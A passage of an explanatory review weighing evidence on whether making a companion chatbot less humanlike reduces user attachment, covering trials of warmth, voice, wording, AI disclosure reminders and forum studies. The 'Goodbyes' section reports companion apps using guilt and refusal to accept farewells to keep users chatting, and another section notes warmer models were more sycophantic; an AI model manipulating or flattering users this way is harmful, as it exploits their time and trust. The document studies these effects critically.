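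The evidence about wanting is less clear. Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across the trial, in the cold conditions as well as the warm ones, and somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. But most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations ended for good on Friday instead of pausing until Monday. People may have been just as attached in the second week but less distressed because the conversations would resume. Some may also have been sad to lose the payments or a pleasant routine, since 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study.

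Participants felt less understood by the chatbots over the same weeks, and the decline was faster with warmer chatbots. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with friendship, in which people usually feel better understood as they grow closer.

Anna Gausen, a colleague of the researchers, made stronger claims in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, on the day the paper came out. She said people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less". But participants only reported how likely they were to seek it, and the researchers didn't check whether they did. Gausen also described self-reinforcing loops of attachment and separation distress. The trial did find that people who were sadder about losing the chatbot were more likely to want AI companionship later, but an existing fondness for chatbots could explain both. Kirk and colleagues call this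 evidence associative.

### One extra case in every twenty

Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They estimated whether each person's liking and separation distress rose or fell over the month, which gave four groups:

| | Distress rose | Distress fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

They describe the 23.4% whose liking fell while their distress rose as showing signals of dependency formation. Warmer chatbots put more people in this group, with an odds ratio of 1.32 and one additional case for every 20 people. Those two figures together imply that about 21% of people with colder chatbots were in the group and about 26% of those with warmer ones. (The odds are 0.21/0.79, or 0.27, against 0.26/0.74, or 0.35, which is 1.32 times as high.)

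The researchers classified people only by whether each trend was above or below zero, however slightly. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 30 to 32 would count. If each trend were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the other, 25% of people would land in this group by chance, so the result doesn't show that a quarter of users were becoming dependent.

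The trial's own totals allow a fairer comparison. Distress rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%. If these changes were independent, 29% of participants (0.682 × 0.425) would have had both. In fact, 23.4% did, which is fewer than expected by chance. For most participants, liking and distress moved in the same direction.

Chance can't easily explain the difference between the warm and cold chatbots, because it should affect both groups equally. But the average rating drifted down for the warm chatbots and up for the cold ones, and a small drift moves people who were already near zero across it. The extra 5% could therefore be people who developed a worrying pattern, or people whose ratings moved by a point or two along with everyone else's.

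The researchers also found that the gap between wanting and liking grew faster among people in the companion-like conditions, by 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations. That result doesn't depend on the zero line, but it compares averages, so it can't show how many people, if any, had a problem.

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, participants could be counted as showing signs of dependency without finding it hard to stop using the chatbot or neglecting anything else. Other research has a similar weakness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The studies fell short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

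### Saying goodbye

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, so the choice is a useful check on the questionnaires. The 43.9% of participants who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress than the others, averaging 65.6 points against 35.9.

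Some of them were probably just being polite, as the theory of computers as social actors would predict. In the single-session study, 28.0% said goodbye to a chatbot they had just met. The difference between the two figures is a better guide to what a month of conversation adds, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots. They were also fairly common with the coldest, and Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious how such a formal machine would respond. Overall, the warm and cold settings did not differ significantly in how common goodbyes were.

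People who said goodbye at the −1 setting seem to have responded badly: 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. The researchers asked how the goodbye changed people's feelings towards the AI, so this probably reflects annoyance or hurt at a cold reply more than grief. The result involves few people, perhaps 25. Still, Mia's team could easily avoid the problem by making everyday conversation plainer while keeping a courteous reply for users who are leaving.

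### Wellbeing and lonely users

By the end of the month, warmth had made no detectable difference to people's emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing combined) or social health (loneliness and social connection combined). The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect on either of more than about 0.13 standard deviations. Warm chatbots did lift people's mood slightly more than cold ones during a conversation, by about 3 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. People also found cold chatbots just as helpful, so a typical user would apparently lose little from a colder product.

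People who had emotional conversations ended the month in marginally worse emotional health than people who debated policy. The trial had no group that went without AI, so it can't show directly whether the people who had emotional conversations got worse or those who debated policy got better. The nearest substitute for such a group is the participants in the single-session study. Compared with them, people who debated policy for a month were better off by 0.16 standard deviations, and people who discussed their feelings were about the same. If this comparison is fair, the emotional conversations did no harm but took time people could have spent on something better.

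The trial also provides evidence on whether a colder design protects lonely users more or less than others, a question three-factor theory doesn't settle. Participants with poorer social health found the chatbots less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. Kirk and colleagues tested whether loneliness, or any of many other characteristics, changed how people responded to a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics. None of the 104 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These results don't support the idea that warmth affects lonely people in particular, but detecting such differences takes far more participants than detecting an average effect.

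Differences between people were often larger than the effect of the design. Heavy users of AI scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it, almost twice the effect of warmth. Heavy users may have been more prone to attachment to begin with, or their earlier use of AI may have made them more prone to it.

### What else the vector changed

The vector changed humanlike cues and relationship-seeking behaviour together, so the trial can't show which of them caused the attachment. Deleting every "I feel" from Mia's messages would achieve most of the possible reduction in attachment if people responded mainly to claims of emotion, but almost none of it if they responded mainly to the chatbot's interest in them, because Mia would still ask about the interview. Kirk and colleagues also didn't vary a face, a supplied name or a voice, which would need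 a separate trial.

Warmer versions of the model were also more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. In separate tests of the model, sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Some of the extra attachment may therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with people more often, which a company could reduce without changing any humanlike cues.

The conditions were also much milder than those of a companion product. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models of the time, and people used it for less than an hour a week, too little to displace much of their social life. People could form stronger bonds with a more capable chatbot that is available all night, and making it colder could have a larger or smaller effect.

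In the trial, people who had used cold chatbots were 5.8 points less interested in AI companionship at the end of the month. They should have been more interested if coldness left people looking for warmth elsewhere. Coldness therefore doesn't seem to make people want a warmer chatbot, at least when they start with a cold one. Mia's existing users would be in a different position because they already know what the warmer version is like.

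## Trials of voice, topic, wording and reminders

The steering vector in the trial by Kirk and colleagues changed a chatbot's humour, claims of emotion and interest in the user at once. Mia's safety team can change such features separately. Other researchers have tested several of them: the voice, the topic, the wording, the notice that the chatbot is an AI, and its reply when the user says goodbye. The reply to a goodbye had the most striking effect on what people did next, and a company could change that reply without making the chatbot less humanlike.

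### Voice and topic

Freire and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged that its chatbot's humanlike voice could make some users emotionally attached. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tested the average effect of voice on users in a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, to talk to a chatbot with a neutral voice, or to talk to one with a more engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

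The researchers published two reports on the trial and changed their conclusions in the second, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*.

| | First version, March 2025 | Revised version, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice instead of text | Less loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank with heavy use | No significant effect |
| Personal topics | More loneliness, but less dependence at moderate levels of use | No significant effect |
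| Non-personal topics | More dependence, especially with heavy use | No significant effect |
| Using the chatbot more | Worse outcomes | Worse outcomes |

Many news stories and later papers still repeat the first version. In the revision, personal topics were still associated with slightly lower dependence (a coefficient of −0.09, p = 0.05), but the result was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Comparing two voices with text and two kinds of topic with a free choice, on four outcomes, takes 16 tests. If neither voice nor topic had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

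The lack of significant effects doesn't prove that voice is harmless, because the trial could have missed small ones. With about 327 people in each voice condition, it could reliably detect only differences of around 0.2 standard deviations or more. Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and its users behaved differently across the conditions, but these differences didn't detectably change users' loneliness or dependence.

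The result doesn't contradict Kirk and colleagues either. Their coldest chatbot was much colder than an ordinary one, whereas even ChatGPT's neutral voice in this trial was fluent and sounded human. If Mia had a voice, the trial would give its safety team little reason to expect that making the voice flatter would have much effect. The trial is weaker evidence about how the change would affect someone who had listened to one particular voice every night for a year.

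The two trials' findings on topic are harder to reconcile. Emotional topics clearly increased reliance in the British trial, but personal topics did not increase emotional dependence in this one. The difference between reliance and emotional dependence may fully explain this.

### Heavy use

In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, spent less time with other people and were more dependent on the chatbot. This is the trial's most quoted finding, but the associations were small. They are also only correlations, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not how long people used the chatbot. People who were lonely that month may have chatted more because they were lonely. The MIT Media Lab warned when it presented the first results that the trial could not establish causation for personal factors such as time spent using the chatbot.

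A daily time limit would help people if long sessions make them lonelier, but if loneliness causes the long sessions, a limit would take away something lonely people were using without making them less lonely.

*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on an experiment from the economics network CESifo that followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. An experiment of that size can detect effects too small for most chatbot trials to find. But it concerns whether people talk to a chatbot at all, so it doesn't show what happens when a company removes a chatbot's face and people keep talking to it.

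### Rewriting the text

Wording is the cheapest thing for a company to change. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to make a system's text less humanlike, drawn from earlier research and from a study in which people edited the text themselves. The edits include cutting "I" and claims of feelings or human experiences, making the tone less conversational, and stating that the writer is an AI. The list is useful for testing one edit at a time, but Cheng and colleagues did not test whether any of the edits makes users less attached.

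This table shows what such edits would leave behind in real chatbot messages. The original messages come from *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who turned to AI for emotional support, but the edits are invented.

| Original | Less humanlike edit | What the edit keeps |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so damn proud of you" | "That is a real achievement." | Praise |
| "I feel this in my bones" | "That sounds painful." | A reply that fits what the user said |
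| "I'm here to listen either way, no judgement" | "You can write as much or as little as you like." | An invitation to confide |
| "I'll always be here for you whenever you want to chat" | "This service is available at any time." | Constant availability |

The last row is the most awkward for de-anthropomorphised design. Participants often said they relied on AI for support because it was always available, and the chatbot had repeatedly reminded twelve of them that it was. The edited line contains no "I", no feelings and no promise of loyalty, but a user who can't sleep still learns from it that the app is available. To weaken this reason for relying on the app, Mia's team would have to stop advertising its availability altogether.

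In *CompanionSim*, a study of chatbot wording, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) had a language model write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 companion-like behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, claiming a relationship with the user, or claiming emotions or a body. In others, it gave an AI disclaimer, was dismissive ("I think that you need to be realistic") or showed no special behaviour. The opening messages were the same across behaviours, so the chatbot's manner was the main difference. A group of 628 Americans rated the conversations, followed by another 3,646 people in the US, the UK, India and Nigeria.

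In both groups, companion-like behaviour made raters like the chatbot less and trust its competence less. In the larger group, it also made the chatbot seem less humanlike. If users reacted like these raters, deleting such lines from Mia's messages could make the chatbot seem more likeable and more human. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that people were less attached to the warmest chatbot than to a moderately warm one.

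But the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and a line that puts off an observer may please the lonely person it was written for. Anthis and colleagues didn't measure attachment, and the raters couldn't have become attached to a chatbot by reading a transcript. The study shows that designers can't assume humanlike wording makes a chatbot seem more humanlike.

### Talking about oneself

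A chatbot that talks about its own life may build closeness more effectively than one that uses endearments. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested this with German university students. Each student and a partner spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions, which were either small talk or more personal. The student then showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

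Real students had written some of the partner's answers in advance, and a language model playing invented students with names and biographies had written the rest. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48 on the nine-step scale) than to the real students (3.85). The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words.

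This suggests that Mia's team should look at any invented autobiography before it worries about the word "I". But the evidence is thin, because the personal questions used only six sets each of AI and human answers, which must have differed in other ways too. The study also bears on theories of attachment, because people felt closer by the end even though the answers were written in advance and couldn't respond to what they had said. Replies that fit the user's words evidently aren't needed for a first feeling of closeness, though they may still matter over a year.

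### Names, faces and confiding

A humanlike name or face could affect attachment by changing how much people confide. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), a study of people using AI companions over time, found that confiding can heighten dependence and attachment. It also found that companionship may deepen through regular use even when people confide nothing very personal.

*Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of chatbots and mental health, notes that humanlike features sometimes make people disclose less to a counselling chatbot, perhaps for fear of being judged. If so, replacing Mia's face with an icon could lead some users to tell it more, which might make them more attached. The review also reports that a failure such as a password error can feel like rejection when the product is humanlike, so a plainer design may spare users some hurt even if it doesn't reduce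 their attachment.

### What the Replika trial found

Researchers can also test whether people who see a chatbot as more humanlike are more affected by it. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. Replika is a companion product much like Mia, and closer to it than ChatGPT is.

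On average, Replika made no significant difference to people's loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who began the trial wanting company and support tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier participants did not (0.03). This complicates three-factor theory, which predicts that people who lack company will see machines as more humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that the wish for contact matters more than loneliness, since some chronically lonely people have stopped looking for company.

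People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said that it had affected their social lives more. Guingrich and Graziano combined these two links in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's association with another runs through a third:

- Each extra point of wanting to connect went with 0.54 more points of anthropomorphism.
- Each extra point of anthropomorphism went with 0.30 more points of reported social impact.
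- Multiplying the two gives an indirect path of 0.16, out of a total association of 0.29.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use Replika or play word games, and they conclude that anthropomorphism accounts for about 57% of the association. This doesn't mean a less humanlike Replika would have had about half the effect on people's social lives, because everyone in the chatbot group used the same product, and how humanlike they found it wasn't randomly assigned. An enthusiastic participant might give high ratings to both Replika's humanlikeness and its effect on their life, and removing its avatar wouldn't change that enthusiasm.

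Some players of the word games attributed a mind to them, perhaps as an opponent, and those players reported more social impact from the games. The link was 0.31, almost identical to the one for Replika. A crossword has hardly any humanlike cues, so a link of this size can arise without them. Part of it may reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

Participants judged whether Replika had helped or harmed their social lives, which isn't a measure of attachment either. Those who saw it as more humanlike mostly said it had helped. A separate 18-item questionnaire on social health showed no link with anthropomorphism. Even if the 0.30 association were entirely causal, a redesign that lowered anthropomorphism by half a point would change reported impact by only 0.15 points, and much of that change could be a lost benefit.

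Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues that did measure attachment. People who used a chatbot for emotional conversations became more attached to it but not more dependent on it, and those who saw it as more humanlike were moderately more attached. This last finding has the same limitation, because attachment may make a chatbot seem more human.

Four weeks after the trial, 65 people in each group told the researchers whether they had kept using the product they were given. In the Replika group, 14 had kept using it for at least a while after the trial ended, compared with 40 in the word-game group. These participants had not sought Replika out, and its face, name and constant expressions of interest did not make it harder to give up than the word games. People who download a companion app because they want a companion may respond differently.

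### Telling users that it is an AI

Reminders that an AI is not human try to correct the user's beliefs without changing the AI's name, face or warm manner. Some laws now require these reminders. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that repeated reminders may be ineffective or even harmful.

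UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* argues that reminders could strengthen the attachment they are meant to weaken. People in relationships with chatbots already know that they are talking to a machine, and they become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding strengthens attachment. A reminder could also hurt someone who is already isolated, by pointing out that their one source of support isn't a person.

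There is good evidence that users already know a chatbot is an AI, but it comes largely from people who are attached to one. Anyone who didn't become attached because they knew this wouldn't appear in studies of human-chatbot relationships. People can also know something without having it in mind, so a reminder could still affect them, just as an on-screen message that the characters are invented would spoil a sad film scene for viewers who already know it.

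The first two steps of the argument are also in some tension. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, it is hard to see why a reminder would make them confide more. It could do so by bringing the fact to mind at the right moment, but then it might also make the relationship feel less real. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a woman who had been discussing the possible end of her relationship said that talking to an AI made her sad because it seemed to mean she had nobody else. She felt this way without being reminded that the AI wasn't human, and an automatic reminder at that point would probably have made her feel worse. Since she was sad about having nobody else to talk to, a message that helped her reach a friend might do more good than one telling her she was talking to software.

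Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also warn that reminders could increase the danger to a suicidal user. Campos-Castillo points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot. In an interview, *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), she also mentions two teenagers who died after talking to chatbots regularly. Both had written repeatedly in their notebooks about "shifting", an online community's term for moving to an alternate reality. She says it is unclear whether interest in such communities led to risky chatbot use, or whether outside stress and mental health struggles drove both. These cases can't show that a reminder has caused harm, but they are a good reason to replace the routine reminder with a crisis response when a user is in danger.

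### What a label does

The study of German students comes closest to a direct test because Kleinert and colleagues told some participants before the conversation that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. All of these participants discussed the personal questions.

People who thought they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner afterwards than those who thought they were talking to a human, by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. They also wrote shorter answers, which suggests they put less into the conversation. But their closeness still grew as they talked, by 1.03 steps on the nine-step scale, or about 85% of the 1.21-step increase in the other group.

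This result fits the computers-as-social-actors theory, which predicts that people's social responses will mostly persist after they are told the truth about what they are talking to. It is also evidence that a label can weaken a bond at the start, which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument might lead readers to doubt. The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

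A single label before a first conversation differs from the twentieth reminder to someone who has used Mia for a year. The students who heard "human" had been given a false belief, but Mia's users already know that Mia is an AI, so a reminder has less to correct. Repetition may further weaken a reminder's effect. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to people using ChatGPT and Claude, notes that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings.

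A proper test would randomly assign existing users of a companion product to a notice at sign-up only, regular reminders, or regular reminders that pause during distressing conversations. After several months, researchers would compare attachment and distress across the three groups. Campos-Castillo and Laestadius call for research on timing and phrasing, and such a trial would also show whether their fears are justified.

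Disclosure is justified even if it doesn't reduce attachment. People have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, since they may share secrets, change their plans or turn down other company because they believe they are. The students who were misled about their partner felt closer because of a false belief, and a company that hid that Mia is an AI would profit from the same mistake. This interest justifies a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever a user asks, but not interrupting users every few hours to tell them something they already know.

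The notice also has to be consistent with the rest of the product. New York's required reminder states that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion". If Mia displays that and then greets the user with "I feel so much better now you're here," one of the messages is misleading. Removing the greeting would make Mia less misleading even if users stayed just as attached.

### Goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 replies that popular companion apps gave when users said goodbye. In 37% of cases, the app tried to stop the user from leaving. Some replies made the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss. Others ignored the goodbye or described physically holding the user back.

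The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Compared with a plain farewell, the manipulative ones increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. The absolute increase is small because few people keep writing after a plain farewell. If a plain farewell led to an average of 0.2 further messages, for example, 14 times as many would still be fewer than three. Across an app's millions of users, though, a few extra messages each every night would add up to a lot of time.

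People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Some of the annoyed ones presumably stayed to object, much as participants in the iCat experiment stopped to explain why they had to switch it off. People also found the tactics manipulative and said they would be more likely to stop using the app, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling.

The experiments measured whether people stayed for a few more minutes, not whether they became attached, and irritated users may even become less attached. But the tactics could take time from users' sleep or their evenings with other people even if they form no bond with the chatbot. A simple remedy is for the company to have the chatbot accept the goodbye.

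Removing humanlike cues wouldn't fix the problem. Guilt works best when it comes from something that seems to have feelings, but an app can make users curious without seeming human. If Mia became a plain icon that answered "Good night" with "1 new insight about your week is ready," it would pass a checklist for humanlike cues and still keep people awake. A reply of "Good night, and good luck with the interview" would fail the same checklist but let the user go to bed.

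## Surveys and community studies of attachment to general-purpose chatbots

Mia would look a lot like ChatGPT if it had a plain icon, no name and "Welcome back" as its greeting. OpenAI gives ChatGPT no face or character and doesn't sell it as a companion, yet some users have fallen in love with it and a few have held weddings. People can therefore become attached to a chatbot without a companion product's face or branding. But ChatGPT still talks like a person, so these cases aren't evidence that attachment would survive the removal of every humanlike cue.

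### How many people use which product

Kirk and colleagues surveyed the 2,028 British adults in their trial before anyone had talked to its chatbots. Over the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots were the most common choice, at 68%, while only 5% had used a product designed for companionship.

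The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which presents the same survey, explains that the 68% and the 5% are shares of the people who reported using AI in this way, not of all adults, and that these people could name several products. About 22% of the whole sample (0.33 × 0.68) had therefore used a general-purpose chatbot for company or support, and under 2% (0.33 × 0.05), or about 33 people, had used a dedicated companion.

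A regulator who looked only at companion apps would miss most of this use. But the figures don't show that plain products are as likely as companion apps to create a bond, because far more people use ChatGPT. Suppose that, out of 1,000 adults, 600 use a general-purpose chatbot and 12 of them become attached to it, while 20 use a companion app and 6 of them do. The general-purpose chatbot would account for two-thirds of the attached people, but the companion app's rate of attachment would be 15 times as high (30% against 2%).

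The survey also measured use, not attachment. The 33% includes both someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get through a bad day and someone who says goodnight to it every evening. The odds of having used AI this way fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 50-year-old's odds were a little over half a 20-year-old's. Heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely to have done it as other people, perhaps because they had more chances to bring up something personal.

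A newer survey had a similar result with a different denominator. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how they used AI chatbots. Among those who used one at least weekly, 31% used it for personal and emotional support, and a quarter had meaningful conversations with it at least occasionally. The question's examples of support included asking for help with important decisions, so some of the 31% may rely on a chatbot's advice without feeling anything for it.

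### A forum for people with AI partners

To find people who are clearly attached, researchers have turned to r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum about relationships with chatbots. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025, when it had more than 27,000 members. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, labeled each post for details such as the product it mentioned and how the relationship began.

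| What the post mentions | Share of posts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| A bond that began unintentionally | 10.2% | 154 |
| A bond the user deliberately sought | 6.5% | 98 |
| ChatGPT or OpenAI | 36.7% | 553 |
| Claude | 3.5% | 53 |
| Character.AI | 2.6% | 39 |
| Replika | 1.6% | 24 |

Many of these users are clearly attached to their chatbots. One said that losing access to a particular ChatGPT model for a week felt like "my heart was ripped from my chest". Another applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for a subscription that would bring their companion back. This user could have switched to a free chatbot, which suggests they didn't see their companion as replaceable.

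Most of the unintentional bonds began when people used ChatGPT for practical work, such as solving a problem or writing something, and fell in love over the following months. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", which is stronger than their figures support. Only a sixth of the posts include how the relationship began, and in 39% of those, the user had sought it out.

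Members also have a reason to say they weren't looking for an AI companion. Newcomers often stress this when they introduce themselves and their partners to the forum, and add that they have jobs, families and friends. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that this presents them as sensible people who happened to fall in love. These accounts may well be true, but someone who had downloaded an app out of loneliness might be less willing to say so.

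### What the percentages can bear

The forum can't show how common attachment to ChatGPT is, since people join it because they already have a relationship with a chatbot or are curious about those who do. The sample includes only Reddit's top-ranked posts, and members of a forum that welcomes happy stories probably upvote them. People who tried an AI relationship and gave it up have little reason to post. For the same reasons, the 25.4% of posts that describe a clear benefit and the 3.0% that describe clear harm are not good evidence that these relationships help people more often than they harm them.

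ChatGPT's lead over Replika is misleading too. Replika's users have a large forum of their own, so they have less need of this one. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model that many members loved, and the upset drew more ChatGPT users to the forum. One of them found it through a hostile post elsewhere on Reddit.

The labels are only moderately reliable. Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-5-nano, label the same posts. Where a post could have several labels, both models chose an average of 50.6% of the labels that either chose. For questions with a single answer, the average correlation between the models was 0.516. Two models can also agree because they misread a post in the same way.

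Labelling errors of this size affect some findings much more than others. Moving 28 posts, fewer than 2% of the total, from "unintentional" to "deliberate" would make the two categories equally common. No plausible amount of mislabelling could close the gap between 553 mentions of ChatGPT and 24 of Replika, although it is still unclear what that gap means outside the forum.

### Users supply the missing cues

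ChatGPT comes without a face or a personal name, so these users add them. One member started by using emoji and saying please and thank you, moved on to terms of endearment, and finally named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. Others generate portraits of their companions, or of themselves and their companions as couples, and print them on mugs and pillowcases, and some wear wedding rings.

They also write the chatbot's personality. ChatGPT lets users save instructions that apply to every conversation, and members share advice on using them. One recommends asking the chatbot to describe its own style in detail, saving the description and pasting it back in whenever the style drifts. The member calls this the companion's "voice DNA". Another planned a document in which the chatbot would pick random numbers for its mood, hunger and how well it had slept, so that it would behave slightly differently each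 day.

Soldiers similarly gave their bomb-disposal robots names and ranks, but a chatbot user can also change how the chatbot behaves, because a saved instruction changes every reply. If Mia's safety team deleted the name and the warm greeting, some users could restore both within an hour. To prevent this, the company would have to restrict what users can ask for, which is a bigger step than removing its own cues.

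Making it harder for people to give a chatbot a name and a face would reduce attachment if the name and face cause it, but would achieve little if people add them because they are already fond of the chatbot. In the story of Edgar Bloom, the endearments came before the name, which fits the second possibility. But this is one person's recollection, and the name may then have deepened the bond.

According to Namvarpour and colleagues, three things make a chatbot relationship feel mutual: fitting replies, continuity and a recognisable character. ChatGPT already provides fitting replies and some continuity. The forum's members create the character themselves, using names, portraits and saved instructions.

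One member's account also casts doubt on reminders that a chatbot isn't human. This person regularly asked their companion, Wren, about the code and probabilities behind its answers, and wrote that hearing about them "made my feelings stronger, weirdly". The user chose to have these conversations, so an automatic notice might not have the same effect. Still, this user fell in love with Wren despite clearly understanding that it was a machine and how it worked.

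### Starting with a task

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, suggest that ordinary use could lead to attachment through what they call path dependence, meaning that earlier choices influence later ones. For example, a worker asks a chatbot for help with a tense email and, while explaining the background, complains about a colleague. The reply is sympathetic and better than the worker expected. The next time something goes wrong, the worker is a little more likely to tell the chatbot instead of a friend. Because the chatbot is never busy or tired, as friends sometimes are, each good experience makes it harder to go back to confiding in friends.

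About a quarter of American users say they have turned to AI for emotional support, but only about 3% of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude involve it. These figures are compatible with emotional support mostly coming up occasionally among people who use chatbots for other things.

The main evidence comes from the four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which participants said at the start and end whether they would rather discuss personal matters with a person or an AI.

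| Assigned topic | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Free choice | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, the personal conversations probably did cause the shift. But the shift was in what people said they would prefer, and nobody checked whom they actually turned to. In the same trial, topic had no significant effect on emotional dependence or time spent with other people. Some participants may have learned that ChatGPT is more useful for personal problems than they had thought, which isn't harmful in itself.

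The trial also tested only the first part of the argument, that using a chatbot changes people's preferences. For path dependence, the changed preference must then lead to more use, and more use must change the preference further. Participants had to talk to the chatbot every day whatever they preferred, so the trial couldn't show whether those who came to prefer AI would have returned to it more often.

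If Shi and colleagues are right, a plain appearance does little to prevent attachment, because attachment of this kind starts with a useful answer. Wording could still matter. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, and an impersonal reply about the email might not have led the worker to say more about the colleague.

### Assistants and companions

Replika and ChatGPT have very different branding, but their heaviest users want some of the same things. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 users of each product who had used it for more than three hours a week for at least a month, and interviewed 30 heavy users. As the researchers had predicted, people used Replika more socially and ChatGPT more practically. But some people used Replika for help with writing, and some confided in ChatGPT.

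In both groups, people liked humanlike qualities such as emotional resonance and replies tailored to them. They also liked qualities no human has, including constant availability and endless patience. Many were deeply attached while denying that the chatbot had real human qualities. Removing the humanlike qualities would therefore leave part of the appeal in place, as sociomorphing predicts. Manoli and colleagues can't tell how large that part is, because every participant's chatbot had both kinds of quality.

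People's stated reasons for using a chatbot are also a poor guide to their relationship with it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner" when asked to describe the relationship in their own words. Of the 237 people who also donated their chat histories, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Some of this was role-play, and a person who calls a character their husband may mean it only within the story. Even so, a survey that asks only about main purpose will probably miss many bonds.

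Zhang and colleagues also measured wellbeing with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. People whose main purpose was companionship scored lower (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The gap was wider among those who used the chatbots more intensively (interaction −0.31) and those who confided in them more (interaction −0.38). Overall, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing, whereas in the OpenAI and MIT trial heavier use was associated with worse outcomes.

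These are all correlations from a single survey, so unhappiness may lead people to confide in the chatbots. Since the wellbeing score includes loneliness, people who seek a chatbot's company because they are lonely will tend to score lower from the outset. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were somewhat more likely to use the chatbots mainly for companionship. But social network size and the other characteristics in that analysis together explained only about 3% of the variation, so other factors account for most of what leads people to use chatbots for company.

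The finding on confiding matters for Mia because a plainer chatbot might lead some users to tell it more. If confiding in a companion lowers wellbeing, the redesign could hurt those users while making the product look safer, but it might do them no harm if the link exists only because unhappy people confide more. Researchers could test this by encouraging some users to confide and others to keep to lighter subjects, as in the trials of conversation topics with general-purpose chatbots.

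### Plain to look at, humanlike to read

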